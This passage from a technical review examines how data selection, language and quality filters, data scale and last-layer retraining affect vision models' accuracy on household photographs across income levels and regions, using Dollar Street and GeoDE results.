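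The researchers trained the same network from scratch for 180,000 steps on each selection, which contained 1% of the scenes. They then froze it and trained linear probes on five classification tasks and five segmentation tasks, which label every part of a scene. The table shows how much the average score changed compared with training on the whole archive.

| Selection | Classification | Segmentation |
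|---|---|---|
| GeoSelect | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| Balanced by land cover | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Balanced by climate | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Hierarchical k-means | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Europe only | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Most built-up areas | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Spread evenly over the globe | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Variety within the images mattered more than even geographic coverage. A geographically even selection did worst, and a Europe-only selection beat it on both kinds of task. Kaur and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier satellite experiment, where images from Europe gave better features than an equal mix of continents. GeoSelect's choices depended little on location. The association between a scene's location and its selection was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the Europe-only set.

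The choice of embedding network also mattered when Astruc and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. With embeddings from a satellite backbone, this raised classification scores by 0.9 points and segmentation scores by 1.5. With DINOv2 embeddings, classification rose by 0.3 points and segmentation fell by 0.8, though DINOv2 received only the three visible colour bands and the satellite backbone received ten.

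Hierarchical k-means improved results much less here than in an earlier satellite test by Vo and colleagues. They used it to select half of 18 million images for pretraining, which raised the average R² for tree height estimates across four test sets from 0.51 to 0.61. Their embeddings came from a network trained on the unselected satellite images, so the failure of such embeddings on web photographs may not generalize to other kinds of images.

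Keeping only 1% of images is riskier for household photographs than for satellite scenes. Much of a satellite archive consists of repetitive images of forests and deserts, and discarding most of them loses little information. Photographs from poor homes are already scarce in web pools, so such a strict selection could easily remove the few that exist. Selecting for variety within each image might favour crowded rooms and drop a photograph of a chewing stick on bare ground.

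## Filtering image–text data by language and quality

Developers of image–text backbones usually use captions to discard most of the image–text pairs a web crawl returns. They keep pairs with English captions, pairs that an existing model scores as well matched, or only pairs that meet both criteria. In experiments at Google DeepMind, a model trained on captions from many languages, translated into English, had an income gap of 27.4 points on Dollar Street, compared with 32.5 for a model trained on English captions alone. The evidence that quality filters widen disparities is weaker, and some results suggest the opposite.

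### Learning from captions

SigLIP, a Google model, matches images with captions as CLIP does, but it asks a separate yes-or-no question about every combination of image and caption in a batch. Training minimises

L = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(z_ij (b − t x_i·y_j)))

where n is the number of pairs in the batch, and x_i and y_j are the features of image i and caption j, scaled to length 1. The value of z_ij is 1 when the image and caption belong together and −1 when they don't, and the model learns the numbers t and b during training. Suppose t is 10 and b is 5. A photograph of a charcoal stove whose similarity to its own caption is 0.2 adds 3.05 to the sum. Once training has raised the similarity to 0.8, the photograph adds only 0.05.

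Captions influence which images end up with similar features. If web pages call both a gas hob and a pot on three stones a "stove", training on these image–text pairs pulls the two images' features closer together, which training on images alone is unlikely to do. Captions only have this effect if the pairs pass the filters.

A language filter detects the language of each caption or web page and drops everything that isn't English. Such a filter would remove most of the web collection behind *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, where English pages make up 35% of the total, Hindi pages 0.27% and Swahili pages 0.05%.

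A quality filter targets captions that have little to do with the picture, such as a file name or a shop's slogan:

1. Run the image and its caption through an existing model, often CLIP.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two sets of features, known as the alignment score.
3. Keep the pair if the score exceeds a cut-off, or if it falls in the top 30%, say, of the pool.

A scoring model trained mostly on English will tend to give low scores to captions in other languages, so a quality filter can unintentionally select for English.

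### Training without the English filter

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, a Google collection of web images and captions. The English version has only pairs with English captions. The global version has pairs in all languages, with minimal filtering. The translated version is the global version with all non-English captions machine-translated into English.

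They trained three models on each version from different random starting points, and each model processed 10 billion pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first five tests are zero-shot. The landmark test uses photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries, and MaRVL covers concepts chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. COCO measures how often a model finds the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption.

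| Test | English | Global | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, image for a caption | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

The translated model scored higher than the English one on the first four tests, and the differences are statistically significant. These differences are small for household objects, at 1.4 points on Dollar Street and 1.0 on GeoDE.

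On Dollar Street, accuracy changed much more for some groups of homes, rising in Africa and South America and falling in Europe and North America. The English model recognised 29.9% of the photographs from homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from homes with more than about $2,000. Training on translated data narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy for the poorest homes would have reached 35.0% if accuracy for the richest had stayed at 62.4%, but it was probably slightly lower because the regions with the most rich homes lost accuracy. On MaRVL, the translated model improved on concepts from the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin sets but did about as well as the English one on Swahili and Tamil.

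These accuracies are much lower than the hit rates for SEERv2 and the DINO models because they appear to count only the first guess. The poorest group here also includes incomes up to $200 a month, while the low-income bucket in the Goyal protocol stops at about $90.

Translation accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the global model scored only 0.3 points above the English one on Dollar Street and 0.2 on GeoDE, which could easily be chance. The class names in a zero-shot test are English, so a model that learned about a Kenyan stove from a Swahili caption may not connect the photograph with the word "stove". When Pouget and colleagues trained a linear probe on the image features alone to predict a photograph's country, the global and translated models did about equally well. The object results therefore support translating foreign captions more than simply removing the filter. The study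 did not train an object probe on frozen features, so it is unclear whether a developer who did would see the same narrowing.

The order reverses on ImageNet, where the English model led the translated one by 2.1 points, and on both COCO tests, where it led by more than 5 points. Many developers choose training data by its ImageNet score, which here would mean choosing the model with the wider income gap.

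### Adding English at the end

To keep most of both benefits, Pouget and colleagues propose pretraining on the translated global data, then switching to English pairs for the last part of training. Fifty thousand steps of fine-tuning are often enough, compared with about 610,000 to train a new model. They also tried the opposite order, and mixing the two kinds of data throughout. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

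| Training data | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4 | 43.8 |
| Translated global only | 68.2 | 49.5 |
| Translated global, then English for the last sixth | 70.3 | 45.9 |
| Mixture, five parts English to one part global | 70.3 | 46.4 |
| Mixture, equal parts | 69.7 | 48.3 |
| English, then translated global for the last third | 68.4 | 49.2 |

The proposed order matches the English model on ImageNet and beats it on landmarks, but only by 2.1 points. That is about 32 of the 1,542 test photographs, and little more than a third of the gain from the global data. Mixing did slightly better at the same ImageNet score, but it requires training from scratch.

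Pouget and colleagues write that English-only models stay behind on culturally diverse tests even after fine-tuning on global data. This holds for short fine-tuning, but in their table, a model that switched to global data for the last third of training nearly caught up on landmarks (49.2% against 49.5%). How much English the model sees at the end seems to matter more than the order of training.

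The detailed results cover only landmarks and ImageNet, so it is still unknown whether the income gap on household objects stays at 27 points after the final English phase or rises back towards 32. Because English fine-tuning removed most of the gain on landmarks, a developer should rerun Dollar Street after it.

### Why a quality filter might remove poor homes

In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu and colleagues computed CLIP alignment scores between Dollar Street photographs and their topic names. The table shows the average score in each quarter of the data for three versions of the image network.

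| Monthly income | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 to $195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195 to $685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694 to $1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001 to $19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

The scores rise with income up to about $700 a month and then level off. A filter with a high cut-off magnifies these small differences. LAION's creators chose a cut-off of 0.30 after having people judge which captions were relevant. If ViT-B/32 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 in every income group, that cut-off would keep 7.1% of the photographs from the richest quarter and 1.3% of those from the poorest, although the two groups' average scores differ by only 0.023. This assumption roughly fits the finding that about 75% of photographs in the lowest income range score below 0.25.

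A real filter may behave quite differently, because some of the low scores probably come from Dollar Street's use-based labels, such as "toilet paper" for a photograph of newspaper. On the web, the same photograph might have a caption that mentions newspaper and so pass the filter. The scores show that a filter could favour richer homes, but testing this directly would require counting which images a filter removes from a real pool.

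Translating captions before filtering changes which image–text pairs are kept. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compares two CLIP models, one trained on the top-scoring 30% of a web pool and the other on the top 30% after the whole pool was translated into English. The second model was more accurate on GeoDE in every region. Africa gained the most, at 5.5%, but Europe came second, so the gap between them must have narrowed by less than 5.5%. The two models learned from different captions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better selection from that of better text.

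### Prompts that name a country or poverty

If some low scores come from the prompt's wording rather than the image, better wording should raise them. In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, Nwatu and colleagues tested this with a multilingual image–text model. They reused their 2023 retrieval test, which keeps a fixed number of top-ranked photographs for each topic, and added a country or its income level to the prompt, as in "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon" or "from a poor country".

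With plain prompts, the model retrieved 29.5% of the photographs from the poorer half of homes, averaged over 42 countries. Naming a photograph's own country in the prompt raised this to 41.2%, with improvements in 38 of the 42 countries. Translating the prompt into a main local language worsened retrieval of these photographs in 35 of 39 countries, possibly because the model and the translations are weaker in those languages.

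The next table shows how the added words changed retrieval for each quarter of the data, in points.

| Words added to the prompt | Poorest | Second | Third | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a poor country | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
| Name of a rich country | −2.1 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −5.6 |
| "A poor country" or similar | +7.2 | −2.0 | −13.1 | −15.7 |
| "A rich country" or similar | +2.9 | −1.5 | −8.1 | −6.6 |

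Naming a poor country in the prompt roughly halved the share of photographs retrieved from the richest homes. Some loss was inevitable because each topic has a fixed number of places, so a photograph that moves up into them pushes another out. Surprisingly, even adding the phrase "a rich country" slightly improved retrieval for the poorest homes. Nwatu and colleagues suggest that the model associates a plain prompt with the standard, well-off version of an object, and that almost any addition moves it away from that version.

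As with the Atlas's function-based prompts, part of the disadvantage of poor homes here comes from how the prompts are worded. Adding knowledge about the country to the prompts also helps a model name objects. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) reports that this improved a CLIP model's results on Dollar Street by up to 5.4 points in Africa and 2.6 in Asia. These methods suit an app that knows the user's country, but they don't help a probe on frozen features, which never uses the text network. Someone assembling a training set could also use them to search a pool for photographs of poor homes, which Nwatu and colleagues suggest as a way to balance skewed data.

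### What quality filters did in practice

The 100-billion-pair study has the most direct test of quality filters. The Google DeepMind researchers trained models of the same size, about 300 million weights, on three sets of 5 billion pairs each. The baseline set was a random sample of English pairs. The second contained the English pairs that CLIP scored highest, and the third contained pairs that a classifier trained on multilingual web data judged to be well matched. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent after each model had seen 30 billion examples.

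| Test | English baseline | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Dollar Street, all homes | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Dollar Street, under $200 a month | 33.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Dollar Street, over $1,998 a month | 65.7 | 62.2 | 67.3 |
| Income gap in points | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| GeoDE, Africa | 92.2 | 91.6 | 90.1 |
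| GeoDE, Europe | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Regional gap in points | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The researchers conclude that filtering helps on Western benchmarks and hurts on tests of cultural diversity. The CLIP filter fits that description overall, but it lowered scores more for the richest homes (3.4 points) than for the poorest (0.8), which narrowed the income gap. The opposite would be more likely if the filter had removed mainly pictures of poor homes. Its benefit on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points after 1 billion training examples to 0.4 after 30 billion.

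The classifier filter's results contradict the general conclusion more directly. The filter raised accuracy on Dollar Street in every income group, with the largest gains, 3 to 4 points, in the two middle groups. But accuracy on landmarks fell by almost half, and the gap between Africa and Europe on GeoDE widened from 2.7 to 4.4 points. The filter may have kept plain photographs of objects with literal captions and dropped images of named places, but the study did not examine what each filter removed.

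The differences for the poorest homes are small enough to be due to chance. Judging by the published percentages, each income group has about 1,077 photographs, so the CLIP filter's loss of 0.8 points is nine photographs. The study appears to include only one training run per filter.

Pouget and colleagues also checked whether quality filtering changes their conclusions. They applied a filter trained on global data, which removed about 60% of the pairs, to both the English and the translated versions of the data. The translated model still led on Dollar Street, by 48.3% to 46.1%, but the two were level on GeoDE. Dropping the English filter can therefore still help when a quality filter is in place. They trained no unfiltered models of the same size, so the effect of the quality filter itself can't be determined from these results.

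### One hundred billion pairs

Perhaps filters matter less if the collection is large enough. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* tests this with a collection ten times larger than any previously reported, with no language or quality filter. The researchers drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs and trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each. Every model trained on 100 billion examples, so a model with 1 billion pairs repeated each pair 100 times. Any improvement from the larger collection therefore comes from new pairs, not longer training.

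Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image–text pairs made no significant difference on the Western benchmarks, but it significantly improved results on the tests of cultural diversity. The researchers attribute this gain to rare concepts that appear often enough only in a very large collection.

| Test | Gain from 10 to 100 billion pairs, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.7 |
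| Dollar Street objects | 1.2 |
| GeoDE objects | 0.1 |
| Landmarks | 1.3 |
| Guessing the country, Dollar Street | 5.4 |
| Guessing the country, GeoDE | 2.7 |
| Guessing the region, GeoDE | 3.0 |

Most of the gain is in predicting where a photograph was taken. The average gain on the three recognition tests was 0.9 points, barely more than on ImageNet.

The income results are weaker still. Scaling to 100 billion examples reportedly reduces the disparity between income groups. The table shows the percentage accuracy on Dollar Street for the poorest and richest groups.

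| Model size | Poorest, 10 billion | Poorest, 100 billion | Richest, 10 billion | Richest, 100 billion | Gap, 10 billion | Gap, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights | 31.6 | 32.0 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| 300 million weights | 35.7 | 33.7 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| 600 million weights | 33.9 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Training on ten times as many pairs raised accuracy for the poorest homes by 0.4 points in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, and lowered it by 2 points in the middle one. Between 1 billion and 100 billion pairs, the gap narrowed clearly in the smallest model, from 32.5 points, but stayed almost the same in the other two. In the SEER experiments with unselected Instagram images, by contrast, going from 32 million to 1 billion images gave a large gain. The benefit of more data for poor homes may level off above a billion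 images, though the two projects used different training methods and tests.

Unfiltered data is also unbalanced. Seven languages with little web text, including Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu, together account for 0.8% of the 100 billion pairs. Raising each of them to 1% reduced the middle-sized model's average error in finding the right image or caption in those languages from 75.0% to 70.1%. The same change narrowed the income gap on Dollar Street from 30.4 to 27.8 points, but nearly two thirds of that came from lower accuracy on the richest homes. In the models trained on 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, rebalancing slightly lowered accuracy on the poorest homes. Adding text in the languages of poorer countries is evidently not the same as adding photographs from poor homes, and much of the Hindi web presumably shows the same products and celebrities as the English web.

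### SigLIP 2

Google followed the recommendation in *No Filter* when it trained its released model, SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). In the training mixture, 90% of the image–text pairs came from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. The data cover 109 languages.

With about 300 million weights and the same image size, SigLIP 2 reached 55.2% zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street, compared with 52.1% for the original SigLIP. Accuracy at guessing the region of a GeoDE photograph, from ten labelled examples per region, rose from 36.2% to 44.4%. When Tschannen and colleagues broke down the Dollar Street results by income and the GeoDE results by region, they found "very minor benefits, or no benefits" over SigLIP.

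The new mixture doesn't fully explain the higher averages, because SigLIP 2 also trains a small decoder to write captions and adds self-supervised training similar to DINOv2's in the last fifth of the run. With 90% English data, it resembles the mixtures in *No Filter* that kept most of the ImageNet score but only part of the gain on landmarks. A developer who wants a multilingual backbone has good reason to choose SigLIP 2 over SigLIP, but there is no published evidence that it narrows the income gap.

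### Is guessing the country a good test?

Several of the largest gains in these studies are in few-shot geolocalisation, which Pouget and colleagues introduced as a measure of cultural diversity. They train a linear probe on frozen image features to predict a photograph's country or region, using 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples of each place. With 25 examples per region on GeoDE, the English model classified 38.9% of photographs correctly and the translated one 50.4%.

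The test is useful because it uses only the image features, so class names, translations and disputed object labels can't affect the result. Models also differ much more on it than on object recognition, so a modest number of photographs is enough to detect the differences. A backbone whose features don't distinguish a Nigerian kitchen from a Spanish one may also have lost details that a probe trained on local photographs would need.

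Features that help identify where a photograph was taken may not help identify what is in it. A backbone that represents mud walls clearly but gives a chewing stick the same features as any other twig could correctly place a photograph in Malawi and still fail to recognise the chewing stick as a toothbrush. Another backbone might give toothbrushes the same features in every country, which is ideal for recognising them but doesn't help identify the country.

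As a check, the table uses published results from five comparisons to show the change on Dollar Street, in points, for guessing the country from ten examples and for zero-shot object recognition.

| Change in training data | Guessing the country | Recognising objects |
|---|---|---|
| English to translated global | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| 10 to 100 billion pairs, largest model | +5.4 | +1.2 |
| 10 to 100 billion pairs, middle model | +5.8 | −0.9 |
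| English baseline to CLIP filter | −10.3 | −2.1 |
| English baseline to classifier filter | −15.2 | +2.3 |

Geolocalisation and household-object recognition moved in opposite directions in two of the five cases, including the one with the largest change in geolocalisation. Recognition here also depends on the text network, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a developer who chose a filter by geolocalisation would have rejected the one that did best on household objects at every income level.

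The Dollar Street version of the test may also reward recognising particular homes. Pouget and colleagues describe dividing the photographs into training and test sets but don't mention keeping each home's photographs in the same set, which would prevent this. All 45 Canadian photographs come from a single household, so a probe that learned to recognise that home would score well on "Canada". GeoDE has a similar weakness, because the researchers shuffled its photographs before dividing them, so one contributor's pictures could be in both sets.

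Geolocalisation accuracy is most useful as an early warning while a developer is designing a filter. A sharp fall suggests that the filter has removed much of what distinguishes one region from another, so the developer should look at the discarded images. The developer should decide whether to keep the filter based on object recognition in low-income homes, measured with the probe or prompts that the finished product will use.

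## Choosing and adapting a backbone that cannot be retrained

Few organisations can choose pretraining images. Most developers download a finished backbone, often the one with the highest ImageNet score that their hardware can run, and can change only what they add on top of it. ImageNet scores predict average accuracy on household photographs fairly well, but they are a poor guide to how accuracy varies between regions. The best-documented way to reduce this variation is to train a new final layer on Dollar Street labels. In one experiment, this cut the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa by at least two thirds on other Dollar Street photographs, but its effect on GeoDE is uncertain.

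### What an ImageNet score predicts

In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) tested 98 published models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. The models ranged from small networks for phones to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image–text pairs. Most came with an ImageNet classifier, so the researchers matched each Dollar Street class to one ImageNet class. The zero-shot models used the Dollar Street class names directly. Accuracy counts only a model's first guess.

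For each benchmark, Richards and colleagues plotted the models' accuracy against their ImageNet accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope is how many points accuracy on the benchmark rises for each point gained on ImageNet. R² is the share of the variation in benchmark accuracy between models that the line accounts for.

| Test photographs | Slope | Gain across the models, in points | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
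| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 18.9 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs of the same classes | 1.18 | 37.7 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 1.37 | 63.0 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-Rendition, artworks and other renditions | 1.50 | 73.4 | 0.74 |
| ObjectNet, household objects in unusual positions | 1.46 | 51.8 | 0.90 |

Ten more points on ImageNet bring about 15 on ObjectNet but only about 5 on Dollar Street. The gain on GeoDE was 33.5 points. According to the paper's abstract, progress on ImageNet is 2.5 times as fast as on global data, but the Dollar Street slope of 0.53 gives a ratio of 1.9. The 2.5 figure fits the other benchmarks, whose slopes are 2.2 to 2.8 times that of Dollar Street.

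The class matching probably explains some of the slow progress. It pairs "roof" with ImageNet's "tile roof", although ImageNet has a separate class for thatched roofs. A network that correctly labels a thatched roof is therefore marked wrong, and a better ImageNet classifier will be marked wrong on these roofs more often. The matching also pairs "bed" with "day bed" and "medication" with "medicine cabinet". Such pairs reduce accuracy everywhere, but they may reduce it more in homes whose objects look least like ImageNet's.

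With an R² of 0.93, ImageNet accuracy can separate a weak model from a strong one, but it is much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. Richards and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained in different ways. The version with the highest ImageNet accuracy, 78.6%, had a gap of 16.1 points between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street, while another version with 77.4% accuracy had a gap of 13.5 points. Of the five special training methods, only AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, narrowed the gap on both Dollar Street and GeoDE, by 0.9 and 1.9 points, differences small enough that they could be chance.

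### Do better models have wider gaps?

On Dollar Street, the gap between Europe and Africa rose from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest, because accuracy in Europe improved almost twice as fast. Richards and colleagues say the gap more than tripled, but this depends heavily on the starting point, since ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points and the best CLIP model had one of 17.0. Much of the increase seems to have happened among networks that recognise few household objects in any region. On GeoDE, the gap did not clearly widen or narrow as models improved.

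Income accounts for part of the regional gap. Richards and colleagues compared the two regions within each of the middle two income quarters of Dollar Street, using one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. Europe led by 6.6 points in one quarter and 8.7 in the other. Both leads are well below the gaps in the full data, although the paper gives no full-data gap for that model.

*DataComp* compares models that were trained with the same code and differed mainly in scale and in their image–text training pairs. On Dollar Street, models with higher average accuracy had a larger gap for low-income households, the worst-served group, which supports the widening trend. On GeoDE, accuracy rose steadily in every region as training scale increased, and the gap did not widen.

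Two comparisons from 2025 don't confirm the trend. Tschannen and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from SigLIP to SigLIP 2, but the gaps between groups changed little or not at all. Siméoni and colleagues report hit rates that contradict the trend, with the income gap narrowing from SEERv2 to DINOv2 and again, slightly, to DINOv3.

These results may all lie on one curve. DINOv3 has 10.0 hits for every miss in high-income homes and 2.3 in low-income homes, so the ratio between them is 4.4. The same ratio is 3.8 for the supervised network in the SEERv2 comparison, 4.4 for SEERv2 and 4.6 for DINOv2. Suppose it were exactly 4 for every model:

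| High-income hit rate | Low-income hit rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 14.1 |
| 60% | 27.3% | 32.7 |
| 90% | 69.2% | 20.8 |

The gap between rich and poor homes widens until the hit rate for rich homes reaches about 67%, then narrows, even though the relative disadvantage of poor homes never changes. Tests that count only the first guess tend to put models on the rising part of the curve. Google's SigLIP models recognise about a third of photographs from the poorest homes and two thirds from the richest, which puts them near the peak, where the gap hardly changes. The DINO models are on the falling part, with top-five hit rates around 90% for rich homes. The curve is an illustration and doesn't prove that the cause is the same in every study.

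For someone choosing a backbone, a narrower gap in points is therefore weak evidence of a fairer model. The hit rate for low-income homes, under the scoring rule that the finished product will use, is a better basis for the choice. DINOv2 shows why one collection is not enough. Its 86-million-weight version had the smallest GeoDE gap of all 98 models, 2.5 points, but still had a large gap on Dollar Street. Richards and colleagues take this as a sign that curated data helps, but DINOv2 also differs from the other models in training method. (They describe its training data as video, but LVD-142M consists of still images.)

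### Retraining the last layer

Richards and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network on Dollar Street's training photographs for five epochs. They tested it on other Dollar Street photographs and on the 20 GeoDE classes that overlap. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the Europe–Africa gap in percentage points.

| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
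|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 23.5 | 17.1 | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| Retrained last layer | 76.8 | 5.5 | 77.0 | 1.6 |

Every region on Dollar Street gained at least 30 points from retraining. The best region scored at most 40.6% before retraining (the average plus the whole gap), and the worst scored at least 71.4% afterwards.

The gain is too large to come entirely from better recognition of poor homes. The original layer could only predict ImageNet classes such as "tile roof" and "day bed", while the new one was trained on Dollar Street's own labels. Some of the narrowing probably comes from removing that mismatch, and a developer could also reduce the mismatch with a better list of class names.

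In the abstract of the paper's first version, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023), Richards and colleagues wrote that retraining reduced the gap on both collections by over two thirds. The reduction was 68% on Dollar Street and 66% on GeoDE, so the claim is right or very nearly right for that experiment. A second experiment in the 2024 version, which varied the amount of training data, gives a different picture:

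| Share of Dollar Street training photographs | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.8 | 9.2 | 71.5 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 62.1 | 5.9 | 77.9 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 69.5 | 3.3 | 75.8 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 73.5 | 3.1 | 76.2 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 76.9 | 1.8 | 76.6 | 4.3 |

With all the photographs, average accuracy is almost the same as in the first experiment, but the remaining gap is 1.8 points on Dollar Street instead of 5.5, and 4.3 on GeoDE instead of 1.6. Richards and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two sets of results would roughly agree if the gap columns in the first table had been swapped by mistake, but then retraining would not have narrowed the GeoDE gap at all. The safest conclusion is that the method narrows the gap a lot on the collection that supplied the labels, and that its effect elsewhere is unproven.

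A modest number of labels gives most of the gain. The usual matched version of Dollar Street has about 21,500 photographs in 96 classes. If the training split holds 60% to 80% of them, then 5% of the split is about seven to nine photographs per class and 25% is about 34 to 45. At GeoDE's price of $1.08 per photograph, the 25% sample would cost between $3,500 and $4,700.

The regional mix of the labelled photographs matters too. In another experiment, Richards and colleagues kept the number of Dollar Street training photographs fixed and raised the share taken in Europe and the Americas from 50% to 100%. The Europe–Africa gap roughly doubled. Adding whatever labelled photographs are easiest to get may therefore produce a wider gap than a balanced set of the same size would.

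### How last-layer retraining fails

The new layer can learn patterns specific to one collection that don't help on others. In the second experiment, using all the labels instead of 10% raised accuracy on Dollar Street by 15 points but slightly lowered it on GeoDE. A developer can detect this only by testing on a second collection. Richards and colleagues don't say whether they kept each home's photographs on one side of the train-test split, so some of the Dollar Street gain may come from recognising rooms seen in training.

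If the backbone gives two objects nearly the same features, more labels won't separate them. The sign of this is that the hit rate for low-income homes levels off far below the rate for richer homes, even as labels are added. A layer shared by all income groups can also favour the groups that are easier to learn, as *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* found in a test on frozen features. A developer can check for this by training a separate layer for each group and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

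Labels that record what an object is used for cause a different problem. Nwatu and colleagues show Dollar Street photographs of charcoal from two homes. It is labelled "toothpaste" in a Malawian home with an income of $84 a month and "stove/hob" in a Togolese home with $321 a month. A layer trained on both has to map similar features to unrelated labels, and its mistakes will include stoves labelled as toothpaste. The remedy is to relabel the photographs by object or to let the product accept both answers.

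Finally, the new layer is trained only on the classes that have labels. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that geographically diverse collections cover very few classes, so they don't consider the method sufficient. If a product has 1,000 classes and gets new photographs for only 96, the layer may predict those 96 too often. Accuracy on the other 904 would then fall, and a test on household objects alone would miss the drop.

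### Which countries to label on a small budget

Ignat and colleagues flagged 422 of 1,501 topic-country combinations as unlike web images, and they recommend spending annotation money on those first. Thirty photographs for each flagged combination would cost about $13,700 at GeoDE's price, compared with $48,600 for all 1,501. The price covers fair pay for contributors but not researchers' time.

They also tested whether photographs from one country can replace those from another. They trained a linear layer on frozen CLIP features to classify photographs by topic, and chose one country at random for each topic as the target. Accuracy was 91.1% with all the target country's training photographs. They then replaced 10% to 100% of those photographs with images from three other sources: the countries that looked most similar for that topic, the countries that looked least similar, and ImageNet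 and LAION.

Photographs from similar countries preserved accuracy best, and their advantage grew as more of the target country's photographs were replaced. Photographs from dissimilar countries generally did worst. When at least half of the target country's photographs were missing, adding labelled images from dissimilar countries or the web could lower accuracy below what the remaining photographs achieved alone.

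Similarity varies by topic as well as by country. On a scale where 1 means identical average features, hats scored 0.96 across countries and religious buildings 0.76. Photographs of hats from one country will probably work for many others, while religious buildings need photographs from many places. Argentina's photographs were the most similar to those of other countries on average (0.91) and Burundi's the least (0.78), so labels from Argentina are the easiest to reuse and Burundi needs its own. Labels from a neighbouring country are not a safe substitute, because distance between countries had almost no correlation with similarity.

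The method can miss the places that need labels most. Ignat and colleagues could not score 3,329 of the original 4,830 combinations because each had fewer than ten photographs. They conclude that these combinations already need annotation, but a list of them doesn't show which matter most. The scores also compare national averages, so if most stoves in a country's photographs burn gas, the average may look ordinary even though the poorest homes cook on open fires. The result is a low hit rate for poor homes in countries that the method did not flag.

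The published experiment tests borrowing from similar countries but doesn't test the flagged list. A developer can test the list by spending a tenth of the budget on flagged combinations and another tenth on randomly chosen ones, then retraining the last layer separately with each set. If the flagged labels don't raise the hit rate for low-income homes more than the random ones do, the rest of the budget is better spent where the developer's own tests show errors.

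### When no repair is possible

Some gaps have no practical fix. The backbone's features may not distinguish the objects, or a company may sell access to its system without releasing the features. In these cases, the developer can publish results by group so buyers know where the system fails.

A useful report gives the number of homes, the hit rate with its interval, and the number of photographs missed per hundred for each combination of region and income. For DINOv3, the line for low-income homes would show 62 homes, a top-five hit rate of 69.6% and 30 misses per hundred. Grouping by income alone would mix the effects of income and region, because African homes supply 56% of the low-income photographs but only 6% of the high-income ones, according to the image counts in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*.

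Combinations of region and income with no data, such as low-income European homes, should be shown as empty. Nwatu and colleagues count 121 countries missing from Dollar Street on the four continents it covers. Some of the countries it includes have only one or two households, too few for a separate score.

Publishing the numbers doesn't reduce errors, and they can be misleading if the product's users photograph different things from the families in the test. Clusters of complaints or corrections from a group with a good published score are a sign of this mismatch. If an app shows its five best guesses, users can correct some photographs whose first label is wrong, but not the 30 in 100 whose correct label isn't among the five.

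### A procedure

1. **Shortlist.** Pick three to five backbones that fit the hardware and licence and that have different pretraining data. Use ImageNet accuracy only to drop clearly weaker models. For models with an ImageNet classifier, *STAMP* offers a cheap second screen. It compares the outputs for pairs of images from the same class with the outputs for pairs from different classes, and computes

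   score = 1 − (average squared difference, same class) / (average squared difference, different classes)

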